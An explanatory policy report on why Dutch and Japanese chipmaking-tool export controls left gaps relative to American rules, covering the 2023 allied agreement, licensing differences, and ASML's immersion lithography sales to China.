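# Export controls on chipmaking equipment: why allied firms kept selling to China and how the gap with American rules could be closed

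## Chipmaking tools and how their export is controlled

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get a government's permission before they send certain tools for making computer chips to certain countries or customers. Official texts call these tools semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). Since October 2022, the United States has used broad controls of this kind to hold back China's production of advanced chips. But Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important tools and answer mainly to Dutch and Japanese law, which has allowed sales and repair work in China that American law forbids to American companies.

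### What the tools do

Chips are made on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In a chip factory, or fab, the wafer passes between dozens of kinds of machine over hundreds of steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern by projecting light from a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools carve that pattern into the material underneath. Deposition tools lay down thin films, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. Inspection and measuring tools check for faults in structures smaller than a virus. The fab repeats the cycle for each layer, with cleaning in between.

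Lithography gets the most attention, because the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use the shortest wavelength. Inside one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into plasma that gives off light, and mirrors direct the light to the wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength. The better ones, known as immersion DUV, pass the light through a film of water above the wafer to produce a finer image. McGuire told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that DUV machines still pattern most layers of every modern chip.

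IAPS estimates that tools make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Many tools cost $5–10 million each, and an EUV machine costs nearly $400 million. Fabs depend on the manufacturers to maintain the machines after delivery, so controls on servicing matter as well as controls on sales.

### Nodes and AI chips

The industry grades chips by "node", a figure in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller figure means smaller transistors, the switches that do the computing, so more fit on a chip and the same computation takes less power. The figure is only a rough guide to how sophisticated a chip is. American rules count a fab as advanced if it makes logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nanometres or below. For memory, the thresholds are roughly 18 nanometres or below for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

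AI requires advanced chips in very large numbers. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but this achieves little if China can make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as a reason for also controlling chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). BIS is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces American export controls.

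Estimates of how well the policy has worked seem to conflict. IAPS puts China's 2026 output of AI chips at 1–2% of what American companies produce. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies that same year (a die is the bare piece of silicon inside a finished chip). Both could be right, since the second estimate is of what the lithography machines could print. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has trouble making in quantity, and many of the dies may not work.

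Chip production in China depends on imported machines. McGuire thinks a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make chips at the 90-nanometre node, which dates from 2004.

### The five toolmakers

Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party profiled them in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Three are American: Applied Materials, which makes most kinds of tools but no lithography machines; Lam Research, which is strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning; and KLA, which makes inspection and measurement tools. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, makes mostly the same kinds of tools as Lam, as well as the machines that coat wafers and develop the printed pattern. ASML, of the Netherlands, has about 83% of the lithography market and is the only maker of EUV machines.

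Tokyo Electron competes with all three American companies in at least one product line, and Applied Materials competes with both Lam and KLA. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an etcher from Lam may therefore be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron, in which case Lam loses the sale and the fab still gets its etcher. People in the field call this backfilling.

No American company competes with the Dutch firm ASML in lithography. Its rivals, Nikon and Canon, are both Japanese. To keep lithography machines out of China, Washington therefore needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to act, or it has to claim jurisdiction over their companies' goods. It has a basis for such a claim because, according to McGuire, the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on components that only American firms make.

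### How a licence works

An exporter first looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, where each type of controlled item has a classification number. It then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. If these checks show that it needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the application, deny it or return it without action.

Whether a controlled tool can be exported depends heavily on how officials judge licence applications. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to approve. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, describe a presumption of denial as a licence requirement in law but a ban in practice. They add that Japan reportedly did not attach one to its 2023 controls, so two governments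 can control the same tool and still approve different numbers of exports.

A licence requirement can apply to a whole country or only to particular buyers. The American restriction on ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion DUV machine, was an end-user control that covered only a select set of advanced fabs. A shipment to SMIC South, which belongs to China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, and has 7-nanometre production lines, needed a licence, but a shipment to a Chinese fab that makes 28-nanometre chips and is on no American list did not. A country-wide control would have required a licence for both. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China altogether, and in late 2023 it also restricted ASML's three newest immersion models for the whole country. In September 2024 it added its own licence requirement for less advanced DUV machines, but McGuire noted over a year later that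 Dutch rules still permitted their export to China.

### Tools for old and new fabs alike

Both of those fabs could use the NXT:1980i. It suits 28-nanometre production and can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. American officials and analysts call such tools "node-agnostic". BIS lists node-agnostic tools that it regards as chokepoints for China under classification numbers 3B993 and 3B994. The list includes lithography machines, etchers, deposition tools, cleaning tools and ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon. The restrictions on these tools depend on which fab receives them.

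A fab's work can change after equipment is delivered. Lawmakers behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten the controls, fear that Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). A fab can also move to more advanced production itself. McGuire lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as being for 28-nanometre development, but where he says evidence points to work well below 28 nanometres. Some fabs with ties to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs AI chips, are across the street from fabs under American restrictions. BIS needs permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect fabs in China.

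It is much less clear how often buyers divert tools to advanced production. The Select Committee wrote only that Chinese buyers "could be" doing so with the NXT:1980i. Large orders do not prove diversion, since a country building many 28-nanometre fabs would also order the machine in large numbers.

The committee and McGuire both want country-wide controls on all node-agnostic tools, so that nobody would have to establish what a given fab makes. Such controls would also restrict China's production of older chips, the kind used in cars and household appliances. The committee partly intends this, because it wants to slow China's growth in those chips too. BIS took the opposite view in 2024, when it described its controls as calibrated to affect advanced production without significantly affecting global supply chains. It conceded that calibrated controls tend to be more complex.

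### Listed buyers and American help

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, Huawei has been on it since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022.

A Chinese fab can fall under American controls without being on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item within American jurisdiction, however basic, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that an advanced fab in China will use it to make chips. Sellers of chipmaking tools also need a licence if they don't know the fab's node.

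Applications for Chinese-owned fabs normally face a presumption of denial. But BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside the licence requirement does the same job. An American company that can point to an unrestricted Japanese equivalent therefore has a better chance of approval, at least on paper.

Another rule covers services. Since October 2022, "US persons", which includes American companies as well as individuals, have needed a licence to ship, install or repair tools for advanced Chinese fabs, even if the tools are wholly foreign. BIS based this on older rules about weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that work on advanced chips could support such weapons. McGuire reports that all American companies then stopped on-site and remote maintenance at those fabs.

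The ban does not apply to individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of a group of friendly countries, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. An American engineer on ASML's staff can thus repair a Dutch machine at an advanced Chinese fab without breaching this rule. Lam cannot send an American engineer to do such work without a licence, because Lam is itself a US person.

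The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad if they are made with American technology or contain parts, such as chips, that are. In December 2024 BIS widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking tools bound for China, but exempted thirty-three countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

### Four gaps

The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own export controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, after talks with Washington, but they did not adopt the rest of the American system. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, compares the American controls with the Dutch and Japanese ones on four points.

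| Gap | American rules | Dutch and Japanese rules | What allied firms may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Country-wide controls on tools that only advanced production needs | Country-wide controls in line with the American ones | Sell certain immersion DUV machines to much of China |
| Buyers | Licence needed for any American tool, even a basic one, bound for an advanced fab | Limits on certain advanced tools only | Sell less advanced tools to advanced fabs |
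| Servicing | Licence needed for US persons to service tools at advanced fabs | Largely no restriction | Keep engineers on site at advanced fabs |
| Components | Licence needed for exports to most Chinese toolmakers, through the Entity List | No restriction, except on parts specially designed for tools under country-wide control | Supply parts to Chinese toolmakers |

The two sets of country-wide rules match on tools, and both leave out some immersion DUV machines. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make those machines, so only they can sell them.

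Allen and Goldston record no Dutch end-user controls, while the Select Committee says that both allies restrict some tools by end user. The accounts differ slightly, probably because Dutch officials consider the customer when they judge an application to export a listed tool, as a Dutch minister said in 2023, but have no equivalent of the Entity List.

The law is part of the reason. America's allies built their export controls on international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and they restrict services only to prevent that spread. They do not share the American view that controls on advanced chipmaking serve this purpose. But Allen and Goldston do not blame limited legal powers alone. Both governments found enough authority in existing law to control tools in 2023, which suggests that political will or American diplomacy also fell short.

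The gaps were still open in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that Washington had made no substantive change to its chip-tool controls since December 2024. 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that in early December Congress was still trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

### Lawful sales and violations

An export violates the controls when the seller lacks a required licence or breaks the terms of one. Tokyo Electron does not break the law by selling an uncontrolled tool to an advanced Chinese fab, even if American policymakers dislike the sale. An American company that ships under a valid licence is also acting legally.

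The Select Committee uses the term "restricted entities" for Chinese companies on any of three American lists and for their known affiliates. Of these lists, only the Entity List governs exports. The Treasury's list limits investment, and the Defense Department's identifies companies with links to the Chinese military. A sale to a restricted entity may therefore have needed no licence. The committee acknowledged this, and it stated that it had not looked for illegal activity and did not claim that any of the five toolmakers had broken American, Dutch or Japanese law.

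A lawful sale can still lead to a violation later. If a 28-nanometre fab in China buys an American etcher and passes it on to a nearby advanced fab, the transfer needs an American licence even though the machine never leaves the country.

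## The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

### The EUV licence

In April 2018 a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine from ASML. Press reports named the buyer as SMIC, and the Dutch government at first granted an export licence, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale but could not do so directly. American rules at the time covered many foreign-made goods only if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell below that threshold, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

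American officials turned to persuasion instead. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials had shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The licence had expired unused in mid-2019, and the Dutch had not renewed it. The American ambassador confirmed the pressure a few days after the Reuters report, according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

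The Dutch "ban" on EUV exports to China began when the government did not renew a licence. In October 2020 Sigrid Kaag, then the foreign trade minister, still seemed to treat the application as open. She wrote in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2020) that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications, and she explained this one to parliament only in a confidential annex.

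The Netherlands needed no new law to control exports of EUV machines. They were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members require licences to export anything on the list, and each member decides for itself whether to grant them. The list did not include immersion DUV machines.

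The episode also caused some resentment. During the dispute, the Financieele Dagblad reported that nearly every party in the Dutch parliament agreed that the Netherlands itself decides who gets an export licence. Arne Weverling, a member of parliament for Rutte's party, told the newspaper that the minister didn't need ambassadors for that.

### The October 2022 rules as a gamble

The Biden administration consulted its allies about the October 2022 rules but introduced them alone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, called this a major diplomatic gamble in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. It said the administration went first because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because it wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

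The American rules restricted exports of eleven kinds of advanced tool to all of China. No foreign company made substitutes for these tools at the time, but there was a risk that one soon would. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of product lines that American companies dominated, because entering them would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share of the market. With American companies shut out of China, that research might have become profitable. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American toolmakers would have lost revenue in China and faced stronger competitors everywhere else.

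The administration could have claimed jurisdiction over any tool containing American technology. McGuire notes that this would in effect have stopped all exports of chipmaking tools to China, from any country. The administration chose narrower rules and negotiation instead.

In a letter to the lower house of parliament, Dutch foreign trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher called the American export controls unilateral (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). She wrote that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff, and that she was talking to Washington about unforeseen effects on competition.

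CISTEC, a Japanese foundation that specialises in security export controls, complained in its comments to the trade ministry, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023), that Washington had acted abruptly and then appeared to use its claims over foreign-made goods to make allies follow. The Dutch and Japanese governments had to spend their energy denying that they were following the United States, while American companies had come to see themselves as victims of backfilling. CISTEC thought the sanctions on Russia had been handled better, because the G7 countries coordinated their rules in advance and Washington exempted allies with similar controls from its own rules on foreign-made goods.

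### The January 2023 understanding

The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023. They published no text, and some officials told CSIS they preferred to call it an "understanding" because details were still open. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and prevent their firms from selling China the equipment that American firms no longer could.

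CSIS inferred the rest from what Washington wanted and what Dutch law allowed. It guessed correctly that the lithography restrictions would extend to immersion machines. It also expected the allies to distinguish between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs, and between advanced and older ones, as the American rules do. The allies' published rules made neither distinction. Officials could still make them when judging applications, and CSIS pointed out that the Dutch might never publish a change from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

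When members of the Dutch lower house asked whether the cabinet had agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher replied that talks with partner countries were confidential and that no change of policy was then at issue. It is therefore hard to say whether the allies later did less than they had promised or the United States had settled for less than it wanted.

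### The Dutch regulation

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023. The government published them in the Staatscourant on 30 June as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and they took effect on 1 September. They require a licence to export six kinds of product from the Netherlands to any destination outside the European Union. These are lithography machines; pellicles, the thin films that protect the patterned plate in an EUV machine; equipment for making pellicles; and three kinds of deposition tool for particular steps in making advanced transistors and wiring. The regulation also covers specially designed parts, software and technology for these products.

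An immersion machine needs a licence if it passes two tests. The first is for resolution, the smallest feature the machine can print, for which the regulation sets a limit of 45 nanometres or less. The formula is

resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the regulation sets at 0.25. Immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have apertures of up to 1.35, so the result is about 36 nanometres and they pass. The best machines that work without water have an aperture of about 0.93. Their result is about 52 nanometres, so they need no licence under this test.

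The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit but sets the constant K at 0.35. That puts an immersion machine at about 50 nanometres, outside the international controls. The Dutch brought immersion machines under their own controls by changing K.

The second test exempts many of these machines. Only those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less need a licence. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier on the same wafer. Good overlay is especially important when a fab prints a single layer in several passes to make features too fine for one exposure. Older immersion machines can also do this, though with more errors, and ASML continued to sell them to China.

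Officials expected the regulation to produce 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. On the day of the March announcement, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect on its finances. Firms could also still export with a licence. The government told the Tweede Kamer in its 2023–24 session that it had granted a few licences for advanced equipment bound for China, and each could cover several shipments.

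### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered more kinds of tool. The trade ministry, METI, listed 23 categories in *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023): eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The controls also apply to the technology needed to design or make these tools. METI said their purpose was to prevent military use.

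Japan's list covered some equipment that the American list of October 2022 did not. According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), one Japanese deposition category covered at least 95% of what the corresponding American entry controlled, and the other ten deposition categories covered tools that the American entry left out.

The draft may also have been stricter than the Dutch rule on immersion machines. In its detailed comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), CISTEC asked METI to add an overlay limit, which suggests that the draft had none. In April 2024 METI proposed changing the technical limits for seven of the 23 categories, including one for lithography. The changes removed the differences from the American rules for those tools, according to CISTEC's *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024).

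| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly controlled products | 11 kinds of advanced tool | 23 categories | 6 kinds of product |
| Destinations | China | All, with simpler licensing for 42 countries and territories | All outside the EU |
| Applications for Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial | Approval possible if there is no risk of military use | Case by case |
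| Tools outside the product list | Licence needed if the fab is advanced | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule |

The largest difference is in the last row. A Dutch exporter must name the end user in its licence application, but it has to apply only if the tool is on the list.

The allies did not adopt a general ban on servicing, but Dutch law covered some of it. Schreinemacher told parliament in April 2023 that staff from the Netherlands would always have to help install the advanced machines and that this work required export licences. This did not cover the machines ASML had sold before the controls, and the Biden administration urged the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing those, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In autumn 2024 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that its wider licence requirement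 would also cover services and certain spare parts for less advanced machines, though companies could still apply for licences.

The allies also did not adopt the American controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers. In December 2022 the United States had put SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped win Dutch and Japanese support, and a weaker SMEE would have suited ASML and Nikon.

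### How far the law explains it

Acting alone is harder for the Netherlands than for the United States because of European law. The EU's common control list largely follows the Wassenaar list, which members, including Russia, can change only by consensus. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), Schreinemacher wrote that the Netherlands would still propose the new controls to the Wassenaar members, but that the chance of agreement was small because Russia could block them.

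Two articles of the EU's dual-use regulation offer a way around this. Article 4 applies to goods that may help to make weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and it read Washington's repeated references to Chinese nuclear weapons research partly as a reminder that the Dutch could do so. The Dutch used Article 9, which required them to notify the European Commission. Other member states could then adopt the same control, but Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few countries have such machines to export.

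The 2023 rules show that the Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods that are not controlled under Wassenaar, although *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a later CSIS paper, claims they cannot. The Dutch minister used a ministerial regulation to control immersion machines, without a new act of parliament, and METI described its own list as a supplement to Wassenaar.

The law is a better explanation for the lack of Dutch controls on particular fabs. Article 9 is suited to lists of products. A ban on selling even basic tools to an advanced fab would need another basis, perhaps Article 4, and the government would then have to argue that the fab's chips contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It had already accepted part of that argument in the explanatory note to the 2023 regulation, which states that advanced chips can be used to develop such weapons. The legal explanation is an inference,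 since the Dutch never gave it as their reason.

In Japan the legal explanation is weaker still. CISTEC told METI that the foreign exchange law, the basis for Japanese export controls, already allowed a list of restricted buyers. Japan had a list of foreign users of concern for weapons of mass destruction and had drawn up a list of banned recipients for its sanctions on Russia. This was CISTEC's own reading of the law, but it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the government's powers over exporters.

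CISTEC wanted a Japanese list of restricted buyers. Companies could check a buyer's name far more easily than find out whether a chip would end up in a weapon, especially since Chinese law restricted the information they could obtain. A Japanese company that refused a sale because of another country's list might also face legal trouble in the buyer's country. If the buyer were on a Japanese list, the company would have its government's support. CISTEC accepted that such a list might be difficult to introduce soon, and asked for one shared with other allies.

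### A narrower aim, and no named country

American and allied officials also described different aims. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Dutch and Japanese texts are mostly about keeping particular tools from military use. Schreinemacher called the Dutch selection "surgical". In Eppink and Schreinemacher's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023), a member of parliament asked why she did not restrict more common technology as well. She answered that she wanted to avoid needlessly disrupting the supply of ordinary chips, but would consider further controls if exports of such technology turned out to threaten security.

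Dutch policy also had aims beyond weapons. In December 2020, almost two years before the American rules, the cabinet had adopted three goals for controlling chip technology: to prevent undesirable end uses such as military deployment, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two could justify fairly broad controls, but the goal of preserving leadership also gave the government a reason not to cut Dutch industry off from a large market.

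Neither ally named China in its rules. The Dutch describe all their export controls as country-neutral, and Schreinemacher argued that the risk differs between transactions even when the destination is the same. Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, said that Japan was not following the American rules or aiming at a particular country. However, Japanese exporters could use general licences for 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and South Korea, but needed individual ones for about 160 others, including China. CISTEC found the official account unconvincing and thought the measures were obviously meant to deter states challenging the international order with advanced weapons.

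### Retaliation, trade and sovereignty

Analysts usually explain the silence about China as an attempt to avoid retaliation. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* calls this the likely aim, and CSIS had earlier given the same reason for the secrecy of the January deal. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned in a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that "China won't just swallow this". China was also reportedly considering restrictions on technology for processing rare earths, metals that are used in many electronic products and whose supply China dominates.

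The official Dutch reply avoided mentioning fear. Schreinemacher's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) states that trade with China was worth €73 billion in 2021 and that the Chinese market would remain an important source of income for Dutch companies. In it, the minister also promised to keep explaining the measures to Beijing. The letter shows that the government had the cost of a quarrel with China in mind, but it does not establish that the rules would have been stricter without the threats.

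The commercial motive is easier to document. In her letter of December 2022, Schreinemacher listed the strategic position of Dutch companies among the factors in export control policy, and in her letter of March 2023 she wrote that the choice of products took account of fair international competition. Nishimura said that Japanese companies expected only a limited effect. Neither government published an estimate of what a ban on all sales to advanced Chinese fabs would have cost, so it is difficult to judge how much the commercial motive mattered compared with the legal and security arguments.

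Both governments also insisted that the decision was theirs. Nishimura said the measures were ones Japan considered necessary for itself, and in autumn 2024 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that its controls were national decisions made on national security grounds. But in January 2025 Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", that he expected the same from Trump, and that the two countries were aligned on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). Washington could thus influence what the Dutch controlled, but the Dutch wanted to be seen to choose the measures and the timing.

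### The American complaint about delay

American critics object to the timing of the allied controls. Japan's took effect nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch ones almost eleven months after. Chinese fabs could keep ordering in the meantime. The Dutch first widened their rules in September 2024. A second amendment, in force from April 2025, covered only "a very limited number of technologies and goods" (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, said that technological developments may make it necessary to change the rules. Japan extended its general export control lists again in May 2025 to keep important and emerging technologies from military use (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）*, 2025).

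McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that significant gaps remained between American and allied rules after many years of negotiation. He said these gaps had helped China's most advanced fabs use allied tools and maintenance to expand their capacity and raise their yields, the share of chips that work. The allies had updated their controls, and Japan's 2024 revision brought some of its rules closer to the American ones. But the updates mostly added or adjusted products, while the largest differences concerned buyers, servicing and ordinary parts. McGuire wanted Washington to apply its own rules to allied tools and to exempt each country once it had adopted equivalent controls.

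## ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines

ASML's NXT:1980i is the clearest example of a permitted machine that falls just below the threshold for export controls. It suits 28-nanometre production but can also make 7-nanometre chips. When the Netherlands restricted ASML's newer immersion models in late 2023, Chinese fabs ordered far more 1980i machines.

### Why it can make 7-nanometre chips

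Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. The resolution formula in the Dutch regulation also gives the smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure. The regulation's constant of 0.25 is the physical limit. Engineers call this factor k1, and it depends on the optics and the process, as ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, explains. In mass production about 0.28 is more realistic, which for an immersion machine gives:

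half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture = 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

The pitch is therefore about 80 nanometres. That is fine enough for a 28-nanometre chip, whose closest lines repeat about every 90 nanometres, since the name of a node no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. On a 7-nanometre chip the closest lines repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres, which is too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. An EUV machine can do it in one, because with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, an aperture of 0.33 and the same k1, its half-pitch is about 11 nanometres.

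A fab without EUV can get around the limit by multipatterning, or printing a layer in parts. In double patterning, it prints every second line at a pitch of 80 nanometres, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The finished layer has a pitch of 40 nanometres and a half-pitch of 20. Quadruple patterning halves both figures again, to 20 and 10 nanometres.

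Another method relies less on the lithography machine. The fab prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and then removes the original line, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice leaves four. The new lines align themselves, but the fab needs more deposition and etching, and further exposures to cut the lines to length. This is one reason controls on etchers and deposition tools affect what a fab can achieve with a lithography machine.

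When a fab uses separate exposures, it has to align them very accurately. If the lines and the gaps between them are each 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 3 nanometres to one side, one gap shrinks to 17 nanometres and the next grows to 23. If they are each 10 nanometres wide, the same error narrows a gap by almost a third. Variations in line width make this worse, and ASML warns that even a slight deviation can cause the whole chip to fail. The 1980i does not align exposures accurately enough to meet the overlay test in the Dutch regulation of 2023, so those controls did not cover it.

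### What multipatterning costs

In their report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV has to print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. They estimate that Chinese fabs therefore need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, needs with EUV.

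That estimate may be a little high. Printing 12 layers two to four times adds 12 to 36 exposures, which is 15–45% of 80. But fabs print many of the other layers on simpler "dry" machines, which work without water, so the increase for the immersion machines alone would be larger.

Each added step can also introduce defects. The Hindustan Times reported in early December 2026 that people in the industry put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If a fab needs up to twice the machine time per wafer and gets half the usual yield, each working chip takes up to four times as much lithography time. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process has yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% more than TSMC's.

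### How the restrictions changed what China ordered

The Dutch restricted three models for all of China: the NXT:2000i, the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i. Chinese buyers other than certain advanced fabs could still order the 1980i and the NXT:1970i, which ASML has since retired.

They did so in large numbers. Chinese orders for the 2050i and the 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP found from data that ASML supplied. The committee also worked out China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold worldwide, counted in machines:

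| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, so about 90 went to China. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that they were worth $5–7 billion.

The restrictions explain the choice of model better than the size of the increase. China's share of dry machines rose by 28 percentage points in the same two years, although the Dutch rules did not restrict them. Some toolmakers told the Select Committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, and that they made up for the lost revenue by filling Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This would have raised China's share even without new controls.

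Still, the backlog cannot explain why the immersion share rose by 44 points, or why it kept climbing steeply in 2024. Some Chinese companies were probably buying ahead of restrictions they expected. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### Licensing moves from Washington to The Hague

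On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that ASML would need a Dutch licence to export its 1970i and 1980i machines. Until then the United States had licensed their export because they contain American technology. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* describes the change as bringing Dutch rules into line with the American restrictions of 2023. China's commerce ministry objected anyway and accused Washington of coercing other countries.

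Trade minister Reinette Klever said she made the decision for Dutch security, because advanced chips can have military uses. ASML said little would change for the company, according to Techzine's *Nederland "harmoniseert" ASML-restricties met VS*.

On paper, the change was larger than that, because the American requirement had applied only to certain fabs, while the Dutch one applied to every export outside the European Union. Selling the 1980i to any fab in China now required a licence, but it was not banned. More than a year later, heise online's *Lithography systems* still described the NXT:1980Di, a version of the machine, as one that ASML was allowed to sell to China. Dutch officials most likely approved applications for fabs that the American rules had not covered, which would also explain ASML's calm.

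After the transfer, Dutch officials rather than American ones decided each application. If the US government wanted fewer approvals, it had to persuade the Dutch government or claim jurisdiction over the machines again.

In November 2025 the European Union added some of the Dutch controls to its common list, including those on immersion machines. All member states must now require a licence for them. ASML reported that the change did not affect it, because its machines already needed a Dutch licence.

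The Dutch restricted exports of ASML's newer immersion models in September 2023, but ASML could still sell the 1980i afterwards. Fedasiuk and Torres therefore oversimplify when they treat September 2024 as the end of a two-year window in which Chinese fabs could stockpile machines.

### How many machines Chinese fabs have

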